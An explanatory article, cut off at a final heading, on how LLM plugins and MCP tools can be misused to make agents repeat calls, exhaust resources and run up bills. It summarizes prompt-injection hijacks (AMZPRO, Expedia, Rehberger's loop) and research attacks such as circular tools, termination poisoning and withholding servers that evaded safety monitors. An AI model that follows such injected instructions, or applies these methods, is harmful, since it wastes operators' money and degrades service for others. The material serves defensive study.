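# Plugin misuse in language-model systems: repeated calls, denial of service and attacker-controlled web addresses

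## How plugins work and who can influence them

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up today's flight prices, open a web page or send an email. Developers add these abilities with tools, which are functions that other software can run when the model outputs a request. A plugin is an add-on that gives a model one or more tools.

Plugin misuse means using plugins to harm someone. An attacker may get a model to call a plugin repeatedly until a service slows down or a bill grows, or may direct the plugin to web addresses the attacker chooses. The attacker can often do this without breaking into any system. Placing text where the model will read it can be enough, and many people besides the user can do that.

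### One request through the loop

The travel company Kayak offered one of the first ChatGPT plugins. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reprints a simplified version of the plugin's files. A flight search with this plugin shows how a request normally proceeds.

If a user has installed a plugin, the host (the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) puts the plugin's description and a list of its functions into the context before the user types anything. The context is all the text the model gets for one call. For example, Kayak's description identifies it as a plugin for searching flights, stays and rental cars, and its list includes a flight-search function with a field for the place of departure.

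The user now asks for a flight from Seattle to Boston on Friday. The model chooses the plugin based on its description and writes a tool call instead of an answer. The call is a short structured message with the function's name and the values for its fields. Nothing reaches Kayak until the host reads this message and sends the request to Kayak's server, which searches and returns a list of flights. The host adds the list to the context and runs the model again. The model can then answer the user or write another call, for example to search Saturday if Friday has no seats. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or the host cuts it off.

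OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the announcement that introduced this design, describes the same division of labor, in which a model can only emit text and another process must follow any instructions in that text. As a result, the host receives a well-formed call but no direct evidence of why the model wrote it. A search the user wanted can look identical to one prompted by a hostile web page.

An agent is a model that a host runs in this loop, often for many rounds, until a task is done. Whatever the host keeps from one round becomes part of the model's input in the next. Many hosts now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for the messages between hosts and tool servers. The release notes for its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) give a sample call to a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters". Apart from the message format around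 it, this call has the same structure as the Kayak request.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and developers may build whatever interface they like. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission every time, before making changes, or only before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. Under the two looser settings, a tool that only reads, such as a search or a page fetch, presumably runs without asking for permission.

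### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text, usually to get around the application operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The user may never see this text.

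Older software has a fairly good defence against this kind of trick. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's guide, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database the command and the values separately, so a value that looks like a command is still treated as a value. A language model instead receives the operator's instructions, the user's message, fetched documents and tool results as one stream of tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers bill for, each roughly a short word or part of one. Hosts label the parts of the stream, but the labels are also tokens. Models are trained to follow these labels, which works most of the time but can fail on text designed to defeat it.

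Even with better labels, the model would still have to judge which instructions are legitimate for the task, because plugins depend on models following instructions that the user did not write. These include the description of Kayak's plugin and the instructions that tool servers send about how to combine their tools, which ChatGPT began to read in May 2026, according to OpenAI. A host that removed every instruction from everything except the user's message would stop plugins from doing much of what they are meant to do. An attacker can exploit the model's reliance on judgment by writing text that makes a bad instruction look like a good one.

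Training and filtering make such text less likely to work, but OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to rely on them alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

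### Attackers and victims

The user is the most obvious attacker. A user can type anything, and on a free or flat-rate service someone else pays for the resulting calls. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a rival plugin developer may also pose as a user.

An attacker can publish text on a web page and wait for a model to fetch it with a tool. This requires no account and no contact with the victim. Someone who can post a comment on another person's page, or send an email that a model will summarize, is in much the same position.

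The operator of a tool server has more influence, because every reply from the server goes to the model. A reply can contain instructions or a link to a page that contains them. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, and the client then sends the original call again with the answers attached. This feature has legitimate uses, such as confirming a price before a purchase, but it also lets the server influence how many rounds a task takes. An outsider who hacks a legitimate server can do all of these things too.

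A plugin's author writes its description, which enters the model's context before the user's first question and can influence the model even if the user never needs the plugin. ChatGPT's original plugins had two descriptions, one for people and one for the model, and nothing guaranteed that they matched. In 2023, the plugin's author normally also ran its server. A plugin in today's ChatGPT can include several connected apps, so the author and the server operators may be different parties with different incentives.

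Plugin misuse can harm people who had no part in the conversation. Suppose a page's text gets an agent to request a third party's website hundreds of times. The user waits for an answer that does not come, and the application's operator pays for the tokens and any metered tool. The requests also tie up the model provider's computing capacity, and the third party's website receives traffic from what looks like a respectable company's server. OpenAI's plugin launch announcement mentions rate limits on the browsing plugin to avoid sending excessive traffic to websites. A plugin's own server can also be harmed if users or the platform send it more requests than it can handle.

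### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023 with a dozen outside partners, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, and two plugins of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent email. OpenAI cited this risk as one reason for releasing plugins gradually. The browser plugin could only retrieve pages, not submit forms.

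The first generation of plugins was short-lived. In November 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced custom versions of ChatGPT with "actions", which did the same work as plugins and could reuse a plugin's description file. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install the old plugins or start conversations with them, though they could continue existing conversations until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice in OpenAI's developer forum.

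OpenAI had predicted in its launch post that open standards for such connections would emerge. The standard that caught on was MCP, which a competitor, Anthropic, released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month. Some of those downloads are automated, so the figure overstates the number of people involved, but MCP is plainly in very wide use.

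OpenAI adopted it as well. ChatGPT gained a directory of MCP-based apps in December 2025, and in July 2026 the company merged that directory with the plugins of its coding product, Codex, under the old name "plugins", according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, uses the word more broadly than before, for bundles that may contain written instructions, connected apps or both, and explains that ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it is relevant. Some plugins can also respond to events, such as a change to a document or a reply in a thread. A user has to set this up in advance, but another person's edit can then start a run while the user is away. This gives outsiders some influence over when the loop begins, as well as over what the model reads in it.

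### The plugin store in June 2023

Iqbal and colleagues studied the first generation of plugins to learn what users, plugins and the platform could do to one another if any of them turned hostile. They drew up a taxonomy of attacks, sorted by the attacker's goal and by who attacks whom, and checked it against the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, along with a few later ones. They read each plugin's description file and function specification. Where a hypothetical attack seemed to apply, they installed the plugin and tried the suspicious feature in ChatGPT. They continued until the end of July, revising the taxonomy as they went.

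In the taxonomy, "refusal of service" means that a plugin fails to do what the user asks. The plugin may ignore the command on purpose, or its server may be down, possibly because someone is attacking it. For example, a burglar could benefit if a plugin for a smart door lock refused a command. An unresponsive plugin could also harm the platform. In OpenAI's implementation at the time, it crashed the user's ChatGPT session. "Denial of service" means harm to a plugin's service caused by users or the platform. Users can overwhelm the plugin's server with too many prompts, or crash it with a single input that it cannot parse. The platform could do the same, either out of hostility to a competitor or through a programming error.

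Hijacking is the category with the clearest live example. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction to always reply in English. When the plugin was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered a non-English question in English and kept using English for the rest of the session. The effect was harmless, and there is no reason to think the developer meant harm, but it shows that one plugin's text can control ChatGPT's responses in an unrelated conversation. Expedia's plugin had a similar instruction to use Expedia for every travel question, and ChatGPT followed it even though two other travel plugins were available.

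The taxonomy also includes a plugin that tries to overload another plugin by triggering it. It does this through a request with several parts, in which the output of one plugin becomes the input of the next.

The researchers counted six plugins with the potential for hijacking the platform, two for refusing service to users and one for denial of service by users, compared with 35 for harvesting user data. The method may account for part of that gap, because a specification shows which data a plugin requests but little about how the server behaves under load.

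These are counts of plugins that could do something risky. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks, and they caution that what they found may come from bugs, poor practice or vague interfaces rather than malice. They did not measure how many calls an attacker could provoke or what those calls would cost. OpenAI replied to their disclosure that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and said that users and plugins were also at risk. Safeguards against overload were weak at the time. OpenAI suggested that plugin developers limit the rate of requests to their servers, but did not require it.

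### How OWASP classes the risks

OWASP published its first list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in the same year. Two of the entries are relevant here. In OWASP's *LLM04*, Model Denial of Service, an attacker uses an exceptional amount of resources, which worsens the service for everyone and may raise costs. Most of the scenarios involve a flood of long or difficult inputs, but one is a clear case of indirect injection, in which text on a web page leads a tool gathering information for a harmless question to request many more pages.

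The other entry, OWASP's *LLM07*, Insecure Plugin Design, covers faults in the plugin itself. Typical faults are accepting free text where the plugin should accept a date or a number, and treating everything the model writes as though the user had written it. In one scenario, a weather plugin takes the address of its data source as an input, so a malicious user can substitute another address and feed their own content into the system.

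The categories have changed since then. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August 3, 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security company Invicti, describes the changes entry by entry. The relevant risks rank as follows.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Denial of Service, later Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | no entry | no entry |
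| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Unbounded Consumption is broader than the entry it replaced, covering ruinous bills and the copying of a model through mass queries as well as loss of service. The 2026 edition emphasizes that an input requiring little effort can trigger a very large amount of computation, which chains of MCP tools can multiply. Excessive Agency concerns models with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. It is now the closest match for many of the old plugin problems, though a badly checked input can be dangerous even in a plugin with few powers.

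OWASP's ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often each attack happens. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents count for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims did not report them.

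OWASP (2025) released a separate risk list for agents in December 2025. It treats the model as an actor with tools and memory, whereas the language-model list treats it as one component of an application. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the first two entries. In Agent Goal Hijack, malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. In Tool Misuse and Exploitation, an agent misuses legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. A web page that sends an agent into a long series of pointless fetches would fit both entries, as well as Unbounded Consumption from the language-model list. ATLAS, the research organization MITRE's catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, has a narrower class for exactly this case. In *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an adversary induces an agent to make costly tool calls that waste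 resources and use up a paid budget.

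## How an agent is made to repeat tool calls

An agent's loop normally ends when the model answers, so an attacker who wants repeated calls has to keep the model from answering. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used an indirect prompt injection to make ChatGPT call a plugin repeatedly. He described the attack in a short blog post, *LLM Apps*, signed wunderwuzzi23. In a few attempts, ChatGPT seemed to stop after about 10 calls in a single turn.

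Rehberger did not consider this much of a threat to ChatGPT users. ChatGPT appeared to limit the number of calls, users paid a flat subscription, so OpenAI would bear the cost, and anyone who saw the loop could click a button to stop it. All three safeguards lay outside the model, which followed the injected text. A back-end service that reads untrusted data and calls tools with nobody watching may have none of these safeguards, and Rehberger warned that such a system could quickly become expensive. His post demonstrates the loop in one product and does not measure its cost.

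### Reasons to call again

The most direct method is to instruct the model to call the tool again, as Rehberger did. A hostile tool server can repeat the instruction in every reply, so the loop does not depend on a single sentence far back in the context. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools of this kind that require the model to write a verification marker a certain number of times. Each reply includes an instruction to call again with a higher number. Someone reading the logs would notice such instructions fairly easily, and a well-trained model may ignore them.

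An attacker can keep an agent working without ordering it to continue, by making the task look unfinished. *LoopTrap* (2026) calls this termination poisoning. Text planted in a web page or shared tool distorts the signs the agent uses to judge its progress, so the agent continues after it has done what the user wanted. The study tests ten strategies in four groups: manipulating progress, exploiting cognitive biases, changing the structure of the task, and altering the apparent rewards of continuing.

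A promise of more results on the next page works similarly. Many legitimate tools return a long list in parts, with a marker for fetching the next part, so an agent that needs the whole list is right to keep calling. A hostile server can supply another page every time. Because the page number changes, no two calls are identical, and the log looks like that of an agent fetching a long list.

A status report can make an agent repeat tool calls even if the report is true. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a customer's subscription to business software includes an agent. The customer submits an MCP tool that reports whether a background job, such as synchronizing the staff directory, has finished, then asks the agent to create a chat channel and to confirm, before ending, that the directory is up to date. If colleagues keep changing the directory, the job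 stays pending and the agent keeps calling the tool.

In a test with the model Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made 5 calls when no updates were pending and 40, the most the experiment allowed, when updates kept arriving. The new tool and the altered request each had little effect alone. The agent made 4 calls, none of them to the new tool, when the request was unaltered, and 7 when the request was altered but the tool was absent. Five scanners that look for malicious MCP tools flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues gave them. However, the endless updates were simulated, and the attacker in this scenario does not control them, so a real attacker would need a directory that is busy at the right moment. The agent is also doing roughly what the customer asked, so better resistance to prompt injection would not obviously help.

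Attackers can use false errors to make an agent repeat tool calls, because agents tend to retry after a failure. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives the example of a database tool whose description requires the agent to refresh the session immediately after connecting. Refreshing invalidates the connection, so the query fails. The agent starts over, follows the same instruction and fails again. The danger is greater when the model writes whole programs and the host automatically requests a new one after each failure. With ordinary tool calls, a person has a chance to step in between attempts.

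An error message alone has a limited effect on how often an agent repeats a call. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studies how agents respond when a search tool refuses to answer, with no attacker involved. On questions that the available material could not answer, refusals raised the average number of searches by Search-R1, a search agent, from 2.9 to 4.6 in one setting and from 3.5 to 5.2 in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3 searches on one set of questions, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. The agents soon stopped searching and often answered anyway. To cause a long loop, an attacker probably has to make each failure look as if one more attempt would fix it.

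### Tools that refer to one another

Lee and colleagues also built loops out of several tools. In one group, each tool represents a stage of careful work: analysis, validation, refinement, verification and finalization. The reply from each stage directs the model to the next, and the last reply sends it back to the first on the grounds that the work needs several cycles. Another group adds side tasks, such as testing unusual cases or considering alternative approaches, and its final step also leads back to the start. Each reply suggests a plausible next step, so the waste is apparent only from the whole sequence.

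The code behind the tools is trivial, and the researchers did not tune the text to particular models. They added 14 such tools, spread over three servers, to collections of ordinary tools and left the users' questions unchanged. One experiment used Qwen-Code, a programming agent that developers use in practice, with 44 ordinary tools. Every model could solve the seven test problems in a plain installation. Average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by a factor of 142 for MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. Running time rose by factors of 2.6 to 27.5.

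Some of these runs did not end by themselves. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens before it exhausted the experiment's budget, and it produced no output. The test used only seven problems, so a few runaway cases can dominate the average. Lee and colleagues note that models sometimes enter long loops on very hard programming problems even without an attack, so they tested only problems the models could solve.

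In a second experiment, they used a simpler research agent based on ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They gave it 100 randomly chosen tools plus the 14 hostile ones. Token use rose by a factor of up to 14.6. On graduate-level science questions, most models answered about as accurately as before while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens, so an operator who monitored only the answers would have noticed little wrong. On programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy. The researchers suggest that programming requires repeated checks, each of which gives the hostile tools another chance to draw the agent into a cycle.

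On the same programming tasks, the attack increased GLM-4.7's token use 7.6-fold when the model had only the hostile tools and 14.6-fold when it also had the 100 ordinary tools. Lee and colleagues think normal calls mixed in with the cycle make the repetition harder to recognize. They also tried NoWait, which suppresses words that models use when they begin to reconsider their reasoning. Token use still rose greatly because NoWait shortens individual steps, while the attack adds more steps.

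### Requests reworded to need more steps

A person who controls no tools or web pages can still try to make an agent call tools more often by rewording a request. *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) automates this rewording. The attacker can send requests to an agent and read how it responds, but cannot change the agent or its tools. The reworded request must keep the original meaning, including any multiple-choice options, so that it looks normal and has the same correct answer.

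The attack begins with a preparation phase on 17 sample questions. A language model rewrites each question, the agent tries to answer it, and a program scores the result. A rewrite gains up to 5 points for the number of tool calls, as a share of the maximum allowed, and loses up to 5 for changing the original meaning. A second model criticizes the rewrite, and the first model tries again. This continues for 15 rounds. A third model then summarizes the successful rewrites as eight general strategies. For each new question, the attacker's system picks a suitable strategy and rewrites the question once.

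The average effect was small. Li and Wang tested six models on questions from 13 datasets, leaving out questions that already reached the call limit in their original wording. With a limit of 15 calls, the rewrites added an average of between 1.0 calls (GPT-4.1-nano) and 3.3 calls (Qwen2-VL-7B). With a limit of 40, the range was 0.9 to 3.6, so raising the limit did not generally make runs much longer. However, the rewrites did push a minority of questions to the limit. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of questions that reached it rose by 27 percentage points at 15 calls and by 24 points at 40.

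Accuracy barely changed, going from 52.9% to 51.2% with GPT-4o-mini in the default agent framework. The extra calls came mostly in the middle and late stages of a run, where the agent more often swapped one tool for a similar one, such as a general web search for a search of scientific papers. Strategies learned on one model also worked on another, though somewhat less well, so an attacker could prepare them on a cheap model and use them elsewhere. All six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

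### A tool that withholds its answer

A tool server can push an agent to repeat calls more effectively than clever wording can, because it can withhold a result the agent needs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary MCP servers into hostile ones that release the requested result only after a set number of long calls. The user still gets the right answer in most cases and may notice only the delay.

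The altered server adds two inputs, a step number and a long list of numbers. It presents the list as part of the procedure, but the list's only purpose is to make the model write a lot. If the model sends the right step number and the complete list, the server replies that the work is in progress and requests the next step. If the model abbreviates the list, the server reports a format error and requests the same step again. After the last step, the server returns the same result that the honest version would have returned at once. The tools' names and functions stay the same. Only the text visible to the model and the rule about when to release the result change.

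Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of this text as an optimization problem. Let θ be the server's text, τ the whole run that follows from a user's question, and C(τ) the number of output tokens the model writes during that run. The attacker looks for the θ that

maximizes E[C(τ)] subject to P(success) ≥ p_min,

where E is the average over questions that lead the agent to use the tool, and p_min is the lowest acceptable probability that the agent completes the user's task. The second condition keeps the attack quiet. Without it, the best solution might be a tool that never returns anything, which users would soon report or remove.

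The researchers searched for effective text using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options and spends more effort on the branches that have done well so far. Each branch is a version of the server's text, and each step along it is one small edit made by another language model. A few trial runs show how the target agent responds. A version earns credit for getting the agent through the required calls in order. It earns more for full-length lists only if the agent also makes those calls, so the search establishes the repetition before it increases length.

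Splitting an attack across several calls matters because hosts and providers limit how much a model can write in one response. In these experiments the limit was 16,384 tokens, which caps any attack that only lengthens a single response. Spreading the attack over n responses raises the cap to n times as much. With the standard budget of 6 tool calls, the cap was about 98,000 tokens, and the attacks averaged between 57,000 and 90,000. An earlier attack called OverThink, which hides hard puzzles in the material a model reads, averaged at most about 13,000 tokens in the same setup.

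The six target models were Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. The test used 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tool-use tasks. The largest proportional increase was in Mistral Large's output on BFCL, which rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per question, or 658 times as many. Llama-3.3-70B's output on ToolBench rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens, about 315 times as many. It completed the task while following the attacker's procedure in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%.

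Llama is the most favorable example for the attacker. For Mistral Large in the 658-fold case, the corresponding figures were 78.2% and 83.8%. The gap was widest for the DeepSeek version of Llama on BFCL, at 76.3% against 95.4%. A run counts as a failed attack if the model solved the task but refused the long procedure, so these figures may understate how many users still got a correct answer. Even so, an operator who tracked success rates closely would have had a fair chance of noticing the 19-point drop.

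The search mainly made the attack more reliable. A handwritten template already produced averages of 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, enough for an attacker who cared only about running up costs. On ToolBench with Qwen, the template succeeded in 51% of cases, compared with 81% for the optimized text.

The attack also slowed other users' work on the same hardware. A harmless workload run alongside it lost about half its speed on average. The long runs occupied graphics memory that the server needed for other requests, and peak use of the relevant cache rose from below 1% to between 35% and 74%. This makes the attack a denial of service as well as a way to run up costs. Monitors that checked whether a run looked unsafe flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because they were designed to find dangerous content and the attacks produced lists of numbers.

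Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator built from a modified version of Qwen-Agent, an agent framework. The simulator returned fixed placeholder results instead of using live services, and each task involved one question and one tool. They left out questions that did not reliably lead to a tool call in normal conditions. The figures therefore describe what happens after an agent has chosen the hostile tool and has no other tool available.

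### From the simulator to a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried nearly the same attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They packaged it as a skill, a set of written instructions that a user installs to teach the agent a task, and added a companion program that checked the lists of numbers. The skill presented the procedure as a check that the data were fresh. The agent had its usual system instructions, other skills and general tools, including a command line, and it used commercial models through their normal paid interfaces.

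The increases were far smaller than in the simulator. Input tokens rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times those of an ordinary request, depending on the model and the length of the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the fewest tokens for an ordinary request, about 13,300, but had the largest increase, to 57,400 in the mildest version of the procedure, 91,600 in the middle one and 218,700 in the most demanding. DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed just below a threefold increase in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about four times its normal amount in the two milder versions. In the most demanding version, it used five times as much and did not return the expected result, so the user would have paid more for a failed request.

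Output tokens allow a closer comparison with Zhou and colleagues' results. An ordinary request produced 267 to 719 output tokens in OpenClaw, within the range of the simulator's ordinary requests. Under attack, output rose by a factor of only 2.1 to 15.6, compared with 66 to 658 in the simulator. The main reason is that the OpenClaw agents could write programs, so they produced the 2,000 numbers with a short script instead of typing them out. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 output tokens, even when the procedure required the full list five times.

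Dong and Lu tried to prevent this by changing one number in the list at every stage, so that the agent could not send the same list twice, but DeepSeek read the new number and updated its script. Most of the remaining cost came from the host resending the growing context to the model with each call. A real deployment also already has a large context before an attack, including system instructions and descriptions of installed skills and tools, so any increase is a smaller multiple of the starting figure.

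| Source | Agent | What rose | Increase over normal use | Room for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulator, one tool per task | Output tokens | 66 to 658 times | 6 calls of up to 16,384 tokens |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen-Code, 58 tools | All tokens | 5.5 to 142 times | 1,000 turns |
| Lee and colleagues | ReAct agent, 114 tools | All tokens | Up to 14.6 times | 1,000 turns |
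| Dong and Lu | OpenClaw with a command line | Input tokens | 2.7 to 16.4 times | Release of the answer after 2 to 5 stages |
| Li and Wang | Mainly OctoTools, a research framework | Tool calls | 0.9 to 3.6 extra calls | 15 or 40 calls |

The multiples also depend heavily on how much a model normally writes. In the simulator, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens per question under attack on ToolBench, far more than Mistral Large did in the 658-fold case. Seed-32B's increase was only 66-fold because it normally wrote 1,298 tokens per question, while Mistral Large normally wrote 87. A large multiple can also add little to the cost of a single request. Gemini's 16-fold increase raised the estimated cost from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

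An attack can have a greater effect under realistic conditions. The circular tools affected Qwen-Code, a working product, more than the simpler ReAct agent. These tools never end the loop, and the experiment allowed up to 1,000 turns, whereas the skill in OpenClaw returned its answer after at most five successful stages. Such a loop has more opportunities to continue in an agent with many tools and long tasks. But the agent may also use those tools to shorten the work, as it did with the command line in OpenClaw.

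In a rare comparison of several attacks in one setup, Yu and colleagues tested two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5, on two office tasks with a limit of 40 turns. The Sponge Tool Attack, which rewords requests, produced less than twice the normal number of calls. LoopTrap produced 2 to 10 times the normal number, and Yu and colleagues' own truthful status tool produced 7 to 10 times. The comparison may favor their method because they adapted the other attacks to the setup themselves, but the weak result for rewording agrees with Li and Wang's finding.

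This test could show little more than a tenfold increase, because a normal run on one task took 4 calls and the limit stopped the agent at 40. With a limit of 200, Qwen's calls on the same kind of task rose from 5 to 200, while Sonnet 5 stopped by itself after 26. For an agent that never stops by itself, the reported multiple therefore depends mostly on the limit the experimenters chose.

### Filling memory and disk

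Repeated actions can also use up the memory or disk of the machine that runs the agent. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents for such flaws. Their testing program, AgentDoS, found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents. Fifteen of the flaws have received numbers in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who sends requests through the agent's web interface and uses no hidden text or hostile tool.

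A limit on each conversation may not be enough to prevent repeated calls from exhausting resources. One agent, which could download files for tasks such as literature reviews, limited the number of messages per session and cut off each download after 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes, but it never deleted the files. An attacker could fill the disk by repeatedly starting a new session and requesting another download. In another agent, a user could ask to load the same large web page 1,000 times in one conversation, and the code that handled web pages would fetch every copy and keep them all in memory.

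AgentDoS first searches the agent's source code for places where the program stores data, such as adding an item to a list, parsing a web page or writing a file. It then determines whether the data last for one reply, until the end of the session or indefinitely. From this, the tester can tell whether an attack must succeed with one message, build up over a single conversation or continue across many. AgentDoS discards places that a user cannot influence or that already have a size limit. Across the 20 agents, 2,025 places remained.

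The second phase is a form of fuzzing, a standard technique in which a program sends many varied inputs to software to find one that breaks it. Random changes to characters would rarely work here, because the input has to be a meaningful request that leads the model to use the right tool. AgentDoS therefore records the instructions that the agent gives its model and has a language model write a request that should reach the chosen place in the code. After running the request, it calculates a score:

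score = 0.5F + 0.5R − N.

F measures how close the request came to the target, based on the path through the code and a language model's assessment. R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk that the request used. For data that disappear after one reply, R is the peak during the run, and for other data it is the amount left afterward. N is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected the request, and a higher N makes AgentDoS less likely to select that request again.

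AgentDoS takes the highest-scoring request and has the language model revise it. Until a request reaches the target, the revisions are meant to get the agent to use the right function. After that, they are meant to make it consume more resources, for example by including the address of a 30-gigabyte file. AgentDoS reports a flaw only when the agent stops responding, so all 36 reports were correct. When the researchers removed the revision step, the program found only 16 of the flaws. AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that can write meaningful requests but is not designed to maximize consumption, found 3.

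The number of flaws that AgentDoS missed is less certain. The researchers give a detection rate of 94.7%, or 36 out of 38, but they found the two missed flaws by randomly checking 103 places, about 5% of those that AgentDoS had not flagged. If the rest contain flaws at the same rate, there could be around 40 more, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The test machines also had only the minimum resources that each agent needed, often 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 of disk. A larger server would take longer to fill, but that offers little protection when the agent never deletes its files.

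AutoGPT, one of the affected projects, responded to the report of its download flaw by limiting each file to 100 megabytes and each working directory to 1 gigabyte, and by deleting the directory when a task ends. Developers told Luo and colleagues that they cannot always predict which files an agent will need later, so stricter limits may block files it needs. For example, a literature review may require hundreds of downloads, and a limit low enough to stop an attacker can prevent the agent from finishing it.

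## What repeated calls cost and who pays

An agent that makes twice as many calls usually costs more than twice as much, because the host resends the growing context with every call and the provider bills for all of it again. A long result early in a run therefore raises the price of every later call.

### Why later calls cost more

Suppose the context starts with P tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the host keeps T tokens from each tool result. The first model call has P tokens of input, the second P + T and the third P + 2T. Over N calls, the total input is

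N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the host sends the first result N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and so on. The formula leaves out the model's own tool calls, which also stay in the context but are usually short.

If P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, twenty model calls use 40,000 tokens for the starting context and 190,000 for the accumulated results, or 230,000 in all. Forty calls use 860,000. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the two runs cost $0.69 and $2.58, so doubling the calls multiplies the cost by 3.7. The fortieth call alone uses 41,000 input tokens and costs about 12 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for the first.

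The model's maximum context length limits this growth. When the context is nearly full, the host must end the run or remove some of the context's contents. If it removes just enough to continue, each further call costs about the same high amount, so the total cost then grows linearly.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed the repeated billing directly in *Persistent Billable State*. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 a document search tool and a task that required three pages of results. In one session, the tool added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only. Each of the next three model calls had 404 to 407 more input tokens than the same call in a harmless session. When the tool padded every page, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions of this small test, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker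 in this scenario controls only the results of a tool the operator has already approved, and does not change its name or description.

### Caching, output prices and trimmed history

Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they store the work of processing the beginning of a context and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. Discounts vary, but suppose a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price. In the forty-call run, only 41,000 tokens are new and the other 819,000 are repeats, so the cost falls from $2.58 to about 37 cents. The twenty-call run falls from 69 cents to 13, so forty calls still cost almost three times as much as twenty. The full price can return if a long pause causes the stored text to expire or if a change near the beginning of the context stops the text from matching.

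Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. With both included, the cost of a run is

C = Σ (pᵢ·r_in + oᵢ·r_out),

where pᵢ and oᵢ are the input and output tokens of call i, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. At an illustrative $15 per million output tokens, forty tool calls of 100 tokens each add only 6 cents. Output matters much more when the attack makes the model write at length. The 57,255 tokens that Mistral Large wrote in the 658-fold case would cost 86 cents, and if the host keeps that text in the context, the victim pays for it again as input. Reasoning models add to this, as Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, points out, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output limit does not cover. A metered tool also has its own fee. At a cent per search, forty searches cost 40 cents whatever the model charges.

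A host can save money by trimming the history. If it keeps only the latest result, the forty-call run needs 119,000 input tokens instead of 860,000 and costs 36 cents without any caching. If it also keeps a 100-token summary of each older result, the run needs 193,100 tokens and costs 58 cents. But a summary written by a model requires another model call, which can also go wrong. Khan describes a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the process that shortens the context.

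### One attack measured against different baselines

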